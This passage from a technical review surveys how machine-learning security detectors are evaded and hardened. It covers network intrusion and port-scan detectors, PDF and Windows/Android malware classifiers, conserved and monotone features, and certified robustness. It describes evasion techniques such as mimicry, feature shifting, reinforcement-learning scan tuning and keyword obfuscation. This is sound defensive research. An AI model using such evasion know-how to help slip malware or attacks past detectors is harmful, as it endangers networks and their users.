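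Between 74 and 93 per cent of the altered records broke basic arithmetic relations, for example between total bytes, duration and bytes per second. Zaro therefore repeated most of the attacks and recomputed the dependent values after every step, much as Chernikova and Oprea did in FENCE. The results hardly changed. With larger alterations, the convolutional network caught 20.7 per cent of the attacks, compared with 18.7 per cent without recomputation. Like Li, Zaro did not generate any traffic.

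Records from the same attack could appear in both the training and the test data, which makes detection easier. When Zaro trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the convolutional network's lowest detection rate with smaller changes fell from 90.9 to 80.3 per cent. The random forest and XGBoost still detected at least 98 per cent, but this test did not include the search designed for tree-based models.

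An attacker facing one of these tree detectors might do better to switch to a different kind of attack than to disguise a familiar one. XGBoost caught only 4 per cent of password-guessing attempts and 10 per cent of port scans when it had not been trained on them. Switching helps only if the attacker can achieve their aim with an attack the detector was not trained on.

### Moving attacks towards the harmless average

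An XGBoost detector did much worse against a simpler attack in another study. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, moved each malicious record part of the way towards the average harmless record. If μ is that average and ε is the strength of the attack, the altered record is

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ.

For example, if an attack sends 200 packets and the average harmless connection sends 40, a strength of 0.25 reduces the count to 160. Atif and Ali then rounded packet and byte counts and corrected a few impossible values. Of the 29 features, they held fixed only categories such as the protocol, so the attacker could alter all 23 numerical features, including any that the server sets.

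The paper compares XGBoost with RoBERTa, a small language model, on 15,000 altered attacks and 15,000 unaltered harmless connections from a version of UNSW-NB15. False-alarm rates stayed below 1 per cent because the harmless traffic did not change. The table gives the percentage of attacks each model caught, calculated from the paper's F1 scores and false-alarm rates.

| Strength of attack | XGBoost | RoBERTa |
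|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| 0.1 | 94.7 | 96.8 |
| 0.2 | 45.1 | 94.5 |
| 0.4 | 69.9 | 80.6 |
| 0.5 | 63.2 | 90.3 |
| 0.7 | 49.0 | 86.7 |

Detection by XGBoost fell by more than half at a strength of 0.2, then partly recovered at higher strengths. The recovery occurs because this attack moves every record by the same proportion without checking whether a smaller move would work better. An attacker with more freedom could still choose the smaller change, so they cannot be worse off. Atif and Ali suggest that records cross the thresholds of different trees as they move, and that some of these crossings push the score back towards "malicious".

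Moving attacks towards an average is also a poor way to mimic harmless traffic. If most harmless connections are very short and a few are very long, a connection of average length may resemble none of them. At full strength, all 15,000 attacks became the same record. XGBoost classified it as harmless, but RoBERTa classified it as malicious even though every changeable feature was set to its harmless average. Atif and Ali rightly draw no conclusion from a test that amounts to a single record. They point out that moving each attack towards a similar harmless connection would probably be more effective.

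The results are presented as an upper limit on robustness because some of the changes may be impossible on a real network, but they are not a limit in either direction. Impossible changes would make a detector look less robust than it is, while the crude choice of target would make it look more robust.

The comparison between the models is also uncertain. Atif and Ali trained XGBoost four times but RoBERTa only once, and used part of the test data to choose which version of RoBERTa to keep. RoBERTa also received the feature names, while XGBoost received only numbers. Li found language models and LightGBM about equally easy to fool on UNSW-NB15, although he used different features, models and attacks.

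### Port scans and seeing the detector's features

Li, Zaro, and Atif and Ali all edited records. In *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion*, North, Kaluskar and colleagues (2026) instead sent real probes to a detector running on a Raspberry Pi. A port scan probes many ports on a machine to find out which services it offers. The detector computed 154 features from the traffic, many of them statistics over the previous 3 to 60 seconds. The attacker could set only the delay between probes, the TCP flags and the amount of data in each probe, with 1,250 possible combinations, so it could control most of the features only indirectly, if at all.

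The attacker learned by trial and error, using a neural network that estimated the reward from each choice. It received a reward when the detector labelled a probe normal, a smaller one if it had waited longer, and a penalty when the detector recognised a scan. It saw none of the detector's features in one setting, the 20 most important in another, and all 154 in a third. It never saw the detector's parameters.

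Each run had 500 rounds of 20 probes. The table gives the percentage of probes that the detector labelled normal in the last 50 rounds, as a mean and standard deviation over runs with different random seeds.

| Detector | No features visible | 20 visible | All 154 visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 92.9 ± 2.8 | 61.9 ± 19.0 | 76.9 ± 2.3 |
| Convolutional network | 84.3 ± 12.3 | 84.9 ± 3.9 | 98.1 ± 0.4 |
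| Small neural network | 97.6 ± 1.8 | 96.3 ± 0.5 | 98.3 ± 1.8 |

Seeing more features raised the attacker's success against the convolutional network but lowered it against XGBoost. An ideal attacker could ignore useless features, so the drop reflects how hard it was to learn from the extra information in 10,000 probes. With 20 features visible, the three runs ended with success rates of 37.8, 63.7 and 84.2 per cent, so the average of 61.9 is a poor guide to what a better learner could do. North and colleagues also tried a learning method that corrects a known tendency to overestimate rewards. It did not make the attack more reliable, but they tested it with only one seed per setting.

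A much simpler learner, which saw no features, kept a running average of the reward for each of the 1,250 combinations and usually chose the one with the highest average. In a single run against each of the three detectors, 97.4, 99.8 and 98.1 per cent of its probes evaded detection. When the original attacker could not see any features, it sent exactly the same sequence of probes to all three detectors with two of the three random seeds, so its results against them are less independent than they appear.

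Some detectors may have been easy to evade even without the attacker learning anything. The detectors caught 91.1 to 99.8 per cent of an ordinary scan by a standard tool. But one of them, the small neural network, labelled the attacker's first probe normal in at least 95.8 per cent of training rounds. About a fifth of the attacker's choices during training were random, so at least three-quarters of its random first probes must have evaded it too. This detector seems to have learned to recognise one style of scan and missed most others.

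Evading the detector also did not always help the attacker. One type of probe imitates a reply to a connection request. In the logs that North and colleagues checked, all 5,940 probes of this type drew the same response, whether the port was open or closed, so the attacker could not use them to learn which services were running. In the run they examined most closely, the attacker that could see XGBoost's features often chose this type. It had learned to maximise a reward that did not depend on finding open ports.

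The attacker learned the detector's label after every probe, and this feedback seems to have mattered more than seeing the features. Feedback also helped in Li's follow-up, which tested a detector that returns a set of possible labels, designed to include the correct one 95 per cent of the time. Attacks chosen with a surrogate left this rate almost unchanged, while an attacker who could query the detector's score for the correct label lowered it by up to 19 percentage points. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that intruders on real networks rarely get such feedback, so these success rates apply best to an attacker who can practise on a copy of the detector.

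## Detectors built on features the attacker cannot change

The decision-tree detectors in Zaro's tests may have held up because they relied on the server's replies and other values the attacker could not alter. A defender can try to build in this protection, either by relying on features malware cannot lose or by making the detector ignore changes attackers can easily make. This works only if the features are as hard to change as the defender believes and distinguish malicious inputs from harmless ones well enough.

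### Features that PDF malware cannot lose

A PDF file that uses a script to attack its reader has to contain the script. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) calls a feature conserved if changing it alone destroys the malicious function.

They looked for conserved features in three detectors. SL2013 and its successor Hidost check which structural paths a file contains. A structural path is the shortest chain of references from the root of the document to an object, such as a page or a script. The third detector is a version of PDFrate that uses only whether each of 135 features is zero. For SL2013, the search had three steps:

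1. Delete one object from a malicious file and run the file in a sandbox, an isolated machine that monitors its behaviour. If the file still behaves maliciously, the object's path is not conserved.
2. If the malicious behaviour has stopped, put an object from a harmless file in the gap and run the file again. If the behaviour returns, the path is not conserved.
3. Repeat this for many malicious files and list every path that was conserved in at least one. Drop a path if the files that could lose it outnumber those that could not by three to one or more.

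This left eight of SL2013's 6,087 features. Tong and colleagues then found the corresponding features of the other detectors, seven of 961 for Hidost and four of 135 for PDFrate. Most involve scripts or actions that run when the file opens, but the list also includes the path to the document's pages, which harmless files have too. The third step is lenient, since a path can stay on the list even if attackers could remove it from almost three-quarters of the malicious files that contain it.

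Ordinary statistical selection does not reliably find conserved features, which are the ones the attacker cannot change. SL2013 has eight of them. When Tong and colleagues used statistical selection to pick the eight most useful features, only three were conserved, and they had to keep 510 features to include all eight conserved ones. Some of the best statistical signs of malware, such as a missing author's name, are easy to change because they only reflect the attacker's laziness.

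A detector that used only the eight conserved features withstood a file-changing attack on all 100 test files, but it was not accurate enough for practical use. With false alarms on 4 per cent of harmless files, it missed 11 per cent of unaltered malware. Checking only whether the file contained JavaScript gave the same false-alarm rate and missed 14 per cent of the malware.

### Retraining with conserved features held fixed

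Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features and used the conserved ones to limit a simulated attacker. The attacker starts with a malicious vector x_M and looks for a vector x that

minimises f(x) + λ Σ (xi − x_M,i)², subject to xi = x_M,i for every conserved feature i.

Here f is the detector's score, and λ sets the penalty for changing features. The defender adds the resulting vectors to the training data as malware, retrains the detector and repeats the process. Without the constraint, the simulated attacker could delete the script from a malicious file. The detector would then have to learn to flag harmless files, which would probably make it rely less on the script and raise more false alarms.

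The researchers tested the retrained detectors with Xu and colleagues' attack on real PDF files. The table gives the percentage of the 100 malicious test files on which the attack failed.

| Training | SL2013 | Hidost | PDFrate, yes-or-no features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 16 | 2 | 100 |
| Retrained on altered vectors, nothing held fixed | 62 | 70 | 100 |
| Retrained with conserved features held fixed | 87 | 100 | 100 |
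| Retrained with only JavaScript features held fixed | 100 | 53 | 100 |
| Retrained on the file-changing attack itself | 96 | 98 | not needed |

Holding the conserved features fixed helped both SL2013 and Hidost. Holding only the JavaScript features fixed worked better for SL2013 but much worse for Hidost, so the results depend heavily on which features the defender treats as conserved.

Without retraining, PDFrate withstood the attack when it used yes-or-no features, but the version with numerical features did so for only 2 per cent of files. This may be because Xu and colleagues had often evaded PDFrate by adding pages, which raises the page count but does not change a feature that only records whether the file has any pages.

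Tong and colleagues also tried two versions of mimicry. The original, by Šrndić and Laskov, picks its 30 harmless files at random. The stronger version, Mimicry+, copies from the 30 files the target detector scores as most harmless, and uses only altered files that the sandbox confirms are still malicious. Both attacks are specific to PDFrate, so the researchers could not use them on SL2013 or Hidost.

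After retraining on Xu and colleagues' attack, the version of PDFrate with numerical features largely withstood the original mimicry attack, but Mimicry+ evaded it with most files. Retraining on altered feature vectors protected PDFrate against both attacks, whether or not the conserved features were held fixed. The mimicry tests therefore support retraining on altered vectors but do not show that holding the conserved features fixed adds any protection.

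The constrained detectors also withstood every attack by MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add. Most of the detectors retrained on Xu and colleagues' attack failed against MalGAN every time. As in Šrndić and Laskov's experiments, training against one attack gave little protection from others.

The constraint also reduced the accuracy lost through retraining. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that earlier work found that retraining on altered files drastically increased false alarms. Tong and colleagues measured the area under the curve, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one. It stayed above 99.9 per cent for SL2013 and was about 99.8 per cent for Hidost when the conserved features were held fixed. Both detectors lost some accuracy at very low false-alarm rates, but less than without the constraint.

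### Conserved features that the detector misses

A detector can fail to find a script even if the malicious file needs it. Tong and colleagues tested 376 reverse-mimicry files, which are harmless files with a malicious script inserted. Some had the script in structural paths that SL2013 and Hidost do not check. These files often evaded the detectors that used only conserved features. The retrained version of Hidost, which used all its features, did nearly 20 percentage points better.

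The researchers also designed an attack on PDFrate's conserved features. The PDF format allows keywords to contain character codes in place of letters. PDF readers decode them, but the reimplementation of PDFrate used in the tests did not. After the researchers rewrote seven keywords with character codes, the detector that used only conserved features missed every file. The retrained detector, which could use the other features, still caught 98 per cent. Decoding keywords before counting them would fix this fault.

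### Choosing features by accuracy and effort

Defenders often reduce the number of features to make a detector faster or more accurate. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* proposes choosing the set θ of m features that maximises

G(θ) + λS(θ),

where G is the detector's estimated accuracy without an attack and S is the average of the smallest number of changes that would disguise each malicious input. λ determines how much weight the defender gives to the attacker's effort.

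Choosing features for accuracy alone can make evasion easier. Suppose a spam filter can use only three words. Set A contains one word that appears in nearly all spam and two that add little. The filter is right 97 per cent of the time, but a spammer can evade it by misspelling that one word. With set B, the filter flags any email that contains at least two of three common spam words. It is right 96 per cent of the time, but a spammer whose message contains all three has to misspell two.

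Accuracy alone would favour set A. The method divides S by its largest value among the candidates. With λ = 0.5, set A gets 0.97 + 0.5 × ½ = 1.22 and set B gets 0.96 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.46, so the method chooses set B. A word that repeats what other words already indicate adds little accuracy, but the spammer has to change it too.

The researchers tested the method by selecting a spam filter's features from 500 words. They set λ so that detection of unaltered spam would fall by no more than about 1 per cent. The resulting filter caught significantly more altered spam than one built with ordinary feature selection, with no significant loss on unaltered messages. An attacker who could change up to 20 words still evaded it almost every time, even with a surrogate trained on only 500 emails.

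They also tested the method on a PDF detector that counted 114 keywords, with an attacker who could add at most 50. The improvement was less consistent, and only a few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker knew the detector's parameters. The method tended to choose keywords that were more frequent in malware, because an attacker who can only add keywords cannot lower those counts.

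The experiments also cast doubt on the even weighting used for Android malware. Across 200 linear classifiers, the evenness of the weights barely correlated with the number of changes needed to evade them. One reason is that evenness depends only on the weights. A detector with perfectly even weights is still easy to evade if most malicious inputs score just above the threshold.

The main drawback is computing time. Choosing 100 of 500 words one at a time means evaluating 45,050 candidate sets and simulating attacks on each. S also treats all changes as equally easy unless the defender builds limits into the simulated attack, as the researchers did for PDF files.

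### Scores that cannot fall when content is added

A monotone detector has a score that never falls when a feature increases. If x ≤ x′ means that no feature is lower in x′ than in x, then x ≤ x′ implies s(x) ≤ s(x′). The proof that add-only mimicry fails takes two lines:

An attacker who can only add content turns x into some x′ with x ≤ x′. If the detector flags x, then s(x) ≥ t, so s(x′) ≥ s(x) ≥ t and the detector also flags x′.

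The malware is still detected even if the attacker knows every parameter and copies an entire harmless file into it. But the proof of this requires features whose values do not fall when the attacker adds content. Proportions can fall. For example, a file with 10 suspicious calls out of 50 has a suspicious share of 20 per cent, and adding 150 harmless calls lowers it to 5 per cent. Gimenez and colleagues point out that histograms usually have this problem.

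They also prove that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one after a suitable change to its features. A detector that withstands every permitted change and flags an input must also flag every version of that input the attacker can make. So a detector that withstands all additions can't clear a suspicious file on the basis of harmless content that an attacker could have added.

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, make detectors monotone by setting any negative weight to zero after each training step. In a linear detector, the weights of features typical of harmless files end up at or near zero, and the constant term sets how much evidence of malice the detector needs. The researchers apply the same rule to the layers of neural networks.

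Fleshman and colleagues tested the method on a spam filter and two detectors of Windows malware. The attackers knew each model's parameters but could only add words to emails or bytes to programs. The evasion rate fell to zero for spam and almost zero for malware. They warn that most detectors will lose some accuracy on unaltered inputs, because the detectors can no longer use evidence that an input is harmless.

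One of the malware detectors was MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that other researchers later evaded the version with non-negative weights by appending bytes. The attack worked because of the embedding layer, which converts each byte value into a list of numbers. These numbers do not necessarily increase with the byte value, since bytes are codes rather than quantities. MalConv also fills short files with a special padding value, so an appended byte replaces padding and can lower some of the numbers. The non-negative weights in later layers could not correct for this.

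### Making Windows features monotone

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, went through 13 categories of yes-or-no features to decide what an attacker could easily change. They kept all or part of eight categories and redesigned several features so that an attacker could easily change them only from 0 to 1:

- **Signatures:** An attacker can strip a trusted company's digital signature from a program but cannot easily get one for malware. The feature is therefore 1 when the signature is missing.
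- **Packers:** An attacker can easily switch between packers, which are tools that hide a program's contents. One feature therefore covers the use of any packer.
- **Imported functions:** A program can import the same function when it starts or while it runs. One feature covers both, so switching between them makes no difference.
- **File operations:** Each count becomes a series of features for thresholds such as 16 or 32. Extra operations can turn more of them on but never turn one off.

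They dropped network addresses and metadata in the program's header because both are easy to change. They also dropped the names of mutexes, markers that malware uses to avoid infecting the same machine twice.

Some of the features that Incer and colleagues kept are less fixed than the proof requires. They argue only that removing an import or a file operation is "not trivial". They recorded the file operations by running programs in a sandbox, and malware that recognises a sandbox can stay idle until it reaches a real machine. The detector's most frequently used feature was a reputation score from the security company Symantec. The score depends on how many users have run the program, which is hard for an attacker to fake, but a new harmless program also starts without a reputation.

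### The cost in detection

Incer and colleagues used more than a million Windows programs submitted to VirusTotal between 2011 and 2014. They trained each detector on earlier scans and tested it on the next 40,000. Averaged over five test dates, an ordinary detector caught 74.6 per cent of malware and wrongly flagged 0.9 per cent of harmless programs, while the monotone detector caught 61.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 1.0 per cent. The gap in detection rates ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on the date.

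The researchers call this difference the "cost of security". The monotone detector used only about 100,000 of the 200,000 features, so the experiment does not separate the effect of monotonicity from the effect of using fewer features. An ordinary detector trained on the smaller set would show how much each contributed.

The loss is worth accepting if enough attackers adapt. If the ordinary detector missed every program with harmless content added to evade it, it would catch less malware than the monotone detector once more than 17 per cent of malware authors added such content.

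A defender can also run both detectors and raise an alarm if either one does. In one combination, the monotone detector caught 55.9 per cent of malware and the ordinary one 69.4 per cent, and together they caught 72.9 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 1.1 per cent. An attacker who only adds content could make the pair miss at most a further 17 per cent of malware, the share that only the ordinary detector had caught.

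*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that its detector, MalSets, avoids the usual loss of accuracy. MalSets uses the same kind of text features as Drebin, the Android malware detector described earlier. It converts each feature's text into a list of numbers, keeps the highest number in each position across all the app's features, and passes the results to a monotone final stage.

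Taking the highest value prevents harmless features from cancelling out malicious ones. Suppose a malicious feature contributes 3 and each harmless feature contributes −1. Adding four harmless features lowers the total from 3 to −1, but the highest value is still 3.

Herzog and colleagues tried five families of attack on MalSets. None evaded it, and it had the best detection results under attack. They also report that it performed as well as the best detectors on unaltered apps over a 30-month test period. The proof by Gimenez and colleagues applies to MalSets too, so harmless additions to a flagged app cannot make MalSets clear it. Its accuracy may come from the text conversion. In the test period, 85 per cent of the distinct feature strings had not appeared in the training year. Drebin-style detectors with a fixed list of features ignore such strings, while MalSets can use them.

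### When the attacker can remove content

An attacker can lower a monotone score by removing content, which the proof does not cover. Suppose a detector flags files that score at least 3, and a file has malicious features worth 2, 1 and 1. Hiding the first feature lowers the score from 4 to 2, so the detector no longer flags the file. Microsoft likewise says that an attacker can evade monotone malware models only by removing malicious features.

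In an attack described earlier, Scano and colleagues hid calls and web addresses in Android apps, and most of the apps still worked. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation from their tests, so their results do not show how well MalSets would perform against that attack. A defender could rely only on an Android app's manifest, but the detector would then catch less malware, as already seen with Sec-SVM.

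Fleshman and colleagues expect attackers to turn to rewriting or packing their programs, which takes more work than adding bytes. They suggest running packed programs to observe their behaviour. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotone detectors to logs of a program's behaviour. New lines in the log can't lower the score, so a program can't cancel an alarm by behaving harmlessly afterwards. However, a program can still avoid leaving evidence in the log if it detects that it is running in a sandbox.

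### Combining two views of the same traffic

A defender can also combine different sources of evidence, hoping that an attacker who forges one will leave another intact. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection*, published in September 2026, tested this on 17,577 encrypted connections from malware-infected computers. The detectors had to find connections to servers running Cobalt Strike, a tool for controlling compromised machines.

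One view had 67 features describing packet sizes, timing and repeated contacts with the same server. The other had 16 features from the handshake, in which the two machines agree on how to encrypt the connection. The simulated attacker replaced the features of one or both views with values from a randomly chosen harmless connection. The study measured detection with the F1 score, which balances missed detections against false alarms and is at most 1.

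When the attacker forged the traffic features, the F1 of a random forest that used only those features fell from 0.856 to 0.077. If false alarms stayed the same, it caught roughly 5 per cent of the malicious connections. Forging the other set of features had no effect on it. A detector that combined both sets could still detect some malicious connections when the attacker forged either one, but its F1 fell to about 0.07 when the attacker forged both. Flagging every connection would have given an F1 of 0.711, because 55 per cent of the connections were malicious.

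Raising the number of features the attacker must forge from 15 to 54 may add less protection than it appears to. If the 15 are the handshake features, the other 39 are traffic features, so a defender who already checked the traffic features would add only 15 by also checking the handshake. The researchers estimate that an attacker can change the handshake in minutes by editing configuration files. Changing the traffic is harder because it reduces the attacker's speed, bandwidth and stability.

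A Cobalt Strike operator runs both the malware and the server, so they control both views and can change either side of the conversation, including the server replies that Li and Zaro treat as fixed. Combining sources would protect better if someone other than the attacker controlled one of them, as in joint credit scoring.

The simulated attacker left the connection's duration and TCP flags unchanged, but the detectors still failed, so they must have relied mainly on other features. The study does not report how well the unchanged features would work alone. The attack changed feature values without generating traffic, so some of the resulting combinations may be impossible.

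Combining the views added little even without an attack. The best combined detector had an F1 of 0.878, 0.022 higher than the best single-view detector. The results are also better than they would be on a real network, where malicious connections are much rarer. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, one combined detector caught 13.2 per cent of malicious connections and another caught none.

### Removing manipulable features and observing for longer

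*NetGuise*, a traffic study from October 2026, found that a censor could substantially reduce evasion by removing features that the sender can directly manipulate. Observing more packets also helped, as the earlier figures for 30 and 100 packets showed, but it delays the decision and uses more memory for each connection, which is a serious drawback on a large network.

The sender in this study also controls a program on the user's machine and a cooperating relay beyond the censor, which together can enlarge or delay packets in both directions. The method does not change the number, order or direction of packets, so a censor could try to rely on those features. That would help only if they distinguish the blocked application from permitted ones.

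The sender's success also depends on having access to later packets in advance. In the main tests, NetGuise had access to all 30 packets before altering the first, and it disguised traffic as a chosen application 82.0 per cent of the time on one dataset and 81.8 per cent on another. When it had to alter each packet without access to the later ones, as on a live connection, the rates fell to 33.2 and 5.6 per cent.

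## Defences that prove how many changed features they tolerate

The proof for monotone detectors covers any amount of added content but fails once the attacker removes something. Other defences come with a proof that covers every kind of change, provided the attacker changes only a few features. Researchers call such a proof a certificate. If g(x) is the label a classifier gives to input x, a certificate for r features guarantees that

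g(x′) = g(x) for every x′ that differs from x in at most r features.

The attacker may choose which r features to change and give them any values. If a detector flags a connection with 41 features and certifies that label for three changes, it will still flag the connection after the attacker changes any of the 10,660 possible sets of three features.

Each certificate applies to one input and does not show that the label is correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at r, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and certifies for at least r changed features.

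### Certificates and measured attacks

When an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports tests of an image classifier against several attacks that could each change 10 pixels. The classifier's accuracy was 60.9 per cent under one attack and 41.6 per cent under another. Testing with only the weaker attack would have overestimated the classifier's robustness by 19 percentage points, and an untested attack might lower its accuracy further.

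Accuracy under attack can overstate a classifier's robustness, while certified accuracy can understate it. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, measured both for a classifier of handwritten digits. For more than half of the test images, the classifier's label was correct and certified to stay the same if an attacker changed up to eight pixels. Their attack on 275 of the images had to change a median of 31 pixels to fool the classifier. The smallest number of changes that would fool it on a typical image is therefore probably between 9 and 31.

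### Classifying copies with most features hidden

Levine and Feizi's method, randomized ablation, makes many copies of an input. Each copy shows k of the d features, chosen at random, and hides the rest. A classifier trained on such copies labels each one, and the method returns the most common label.

Suppose the attacker changes r features. There are C(d, k) possible sets of visible features, and C(d − r, k) of them contain none of the changed ones. The chance that a copy shows at least one changed feature is therefore

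Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k).

The attack doesn't alter a copy that shows none of the changed features, so that copy keeps its label. The attack can change at most a share Δ of the votes. If the winning label had a share p before the attack, it keeps at least p − Δ, and it is certain to win if p − Δ is more than one half.

If an input has 41 features, each copy shows five of them, and the attacker changes three, Δ is 0.33. The winning label then needs more than 83 per cent of the votes for a certificate. With 85 per cent, it keeps at least 52 per cent after the attack. With 80 per cent, it could fall to 47 per cent, so there is no certificate, although there may be no real attack that changes the label.

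| Features changed | Share of copies affected | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 62% |
| 2 | 23% | 73% |
| 3 | 33% | 83% |
| 4 | 42% | 92% |
| 5 | 49.7% | 99.7% |
| 6 | 57% | impossible |

Even a unanimous vote cannot certify six changes, because they could affect more than half of the copies. Showing fewer features in each copy raises the maximum that can be certified, to 11 changes if each copy shows two features and 20 if each shows one, but few detectors could label a connection correctly from a single feature.

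The defender has to estimate p by sampling, because there are usually too many possible copies to try them all. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 copies to find the winning label and another 10,000 to estimate its share of the votes. Their certificates hold with 95 per cent confidence. With 41 features and five visible, a defender could try all 749,398 combinations and calculate p exactly.

The classifier also has to recognise which values are missing. In randomized ablation, Levine and Feizi gave hidden pixels a code that no real pixel can have. Another method replaced them with random values, so its classifier could not tell which pixels were real. On images of digits, that method certified robustness to a median of four changed pixels, compared with eight for randomized ablation.

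The next table gives Levine and Feizi's results on digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). The median certificate is the largest number of changes for which certified accuracy is at least 50 per cent.

| Dataset | Pixels | Pixels visible | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Accuracy with ablation | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
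| MNIST | 784 | 45 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 75 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 |
| ImageNet | 50,176 | 1,000 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 |

The loss of accuracy on unaltered images was small for digits, which are simple enough to recognise from 45 pixels, but about 15 percentage points for photographs. Showing the classifier more pixels recovers some of the lost accuracy but weakens the certificate. With 150 visible pixels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 85.2 per cent, but the median certificate fell to four pixels.

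### Giving each model its own features

In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) describe feature partition aggregation. The method divides the features into non-overlapping groups, trains a separate model on each group, and takes a vote among the models. Changing one feature can therefore alter at most one vote.

Suppose 25 models, each using a separate group of features, vote 18 to 7 that a file is malicious. Each vote that switches sides reduces the lead by two. Changing five features can switch at most five votes, which leaves the result at 13 to 12 and the file still flagged. Changing six might make it 12 to 13, but only if the features belong to six different groups whose models all voted "malicious" and the attacker can find values that switch all six votes. In general, the certified number of changed features is half the lead, rounded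 down, with a small correction for ties.

This certificate involves no sampling, so it is certain rather than probable. It also takes much less computation, because the defender runs each model once instead of classifying thousands of copies. On one dataset, certifying a prediction took a tenth of a millisecond, compared with about a third of a second for randomized ablation. The certificate also holds against an attacker who altered the same features in the training data.

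When there are more than two labels, votes for the less popular ones are wasted. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore add a run-off, in which every model chooses between the two leading labels. On CIFAR-10, this raised the median certificate from 11 pixels to 13.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested the method on two tabular datasets. The Weather task is to predict a temperature to within 3°C, and the Ames task is to predict a house price to within 15 per cent. The final prediction is the median of the models' predictions. The table compares the versions of each method with the largest median certificates. Randomized ablation does better here than in the previous table partly because they calculated its certificates with a tighter method, published in 2022.

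| Dataset | Features | Accuracy of a single ordinary model | Separate groups: accuracy | Separate groups: median certificate | Ablation: accuracy | Ablation: median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 95.4% | 62.4% | 13 | 64.7% | 10 |
| MNIST | 784 | 99.6% | 87.2% | 12 | 93.1% | 10 |
| Weather | 128 | 92.6% | 76.1% | 4 | 75.2% | 1 |
| Ames | 352 | 88.1% | 65.5% | 3 | 67.2% | 1 |

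Some of the advantage on tabular data comes from the type of model. The separate-groups method can use decision trees, which suit such data well, but Hammoudeh and Lowd had to use linear models for ablation. When they used linear models for the separate groups too, the median certificates fell to three on Weather and two on Ames, still better than with ablation.

The loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs was large. On CIFAR-10, each of the 115 models received about nine of the 1,024 pixels. Dividing the features also discards information about how those in different groups fit together, so no model can detect a contradiction between them. A mismatch between a controllable feature and an unknown one can expose an attacker, as the worked model showed, but this method misses it if the two features are in different groups.

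Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, surround the examples of each class with boxes instead of using voting. Each box sets a lower and an upper limit on every feature. Suppose a file has two features outside the limits of the nearest malicious box and nine outside those of the nearest harmless one. Changing a feature alters each count by at most one. After three changes, at most five features are outside the malicious box's limits and at least six are outside the harmless one's, so the file is still closer to the malicious box. Pal and colleagues report larger certificates than earlier methods over a wide range on MNIST and on a set of clothing images.

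### When the defender knows which features the attacker controls

These certificates cover changes to any r features, but a defender often has a good idea of which features the attacker can control. Because the proof limits the number of votes the attacker can alter, a defender using separate groups can put all the controllable features into a few of them. The attacker can then corrupt only those groups' votes, however many features they control.

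NSL-KDD has 41 features. By Li's count, the attacker controls 20 directly and nine indirectly, and cannot control the other 12. A defender could divide the 29 controllable features among three models and the 12 fixed ones among six. If at least five of the six fixed-feature models vote "malicious", the connection stays flagged whatever the attacker does with the 29 features, because the vote is at worst 5 to 4. If the defender instead divided the features into nine groups at random, almost every group would contain a controllable feature, and the defence would have no useful guarantee.

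The drawback is that three of the models use only values the attacker can set. They can help catch attackers who do not disguise their inputs, but a capable attacker can make all three vote "benign". If only four of the six fixed-feature models then vote "malicious", the committee labels the connection benign by 5 votes to 4, whereas a committee of just those six would have flagged it. The three extra models are therefore worth having only if enough attackers leave their inputs unaltered.

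The vote tolerates some mistakes about which features the attacker controls. If all six fixed-feature models vote "malicious", the connection stays flagged even if one of them turns out to depend on a feature the attacker can change. A single model trained on all 12 fixed features might fail completely if the attacker could change the feature it relied on most.

A defender can also group features by who supplies them. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a sensor network where an attacker who takes over one sensor can alter its reading in every record. If a joint credit score combined the votes of five models, each using features from a different organisation, one dishonest organisation could not overturn a vote of 4 to 1. With only two organisations, or two views of the same traffic, a vote cannot settle a disagreement.

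### Certificates for small changes

Two methods from 2026 give guarantees against attackers who are limited in how far they can move some features as well as in how many they can change. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) combines the two limits for records that contain both numbers and categories. In a test of predicting income from census records, the attacker could replace up to two categories with any others and also shift the numbers. The method certified over 30 per cent of records when the numbers could move by a total distance of 1.9 standard deviations and no categories changed, but with two categories changed it certified none beyond 0.75. The paper presents this test only as a check that the method works on tabular data.

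*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* offers a certificate restricted to the 14 to 27 features that a sender controls directly. The detector adds random noise to these features many times and takes the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a share p of the votes, the label cannot change while the altered features move by a total distance of at most

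R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function used in the worked model. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. If each of 14 features moves by 0.05, the total distance is 0.05 × √14, or 0.19, which the certificate covers.

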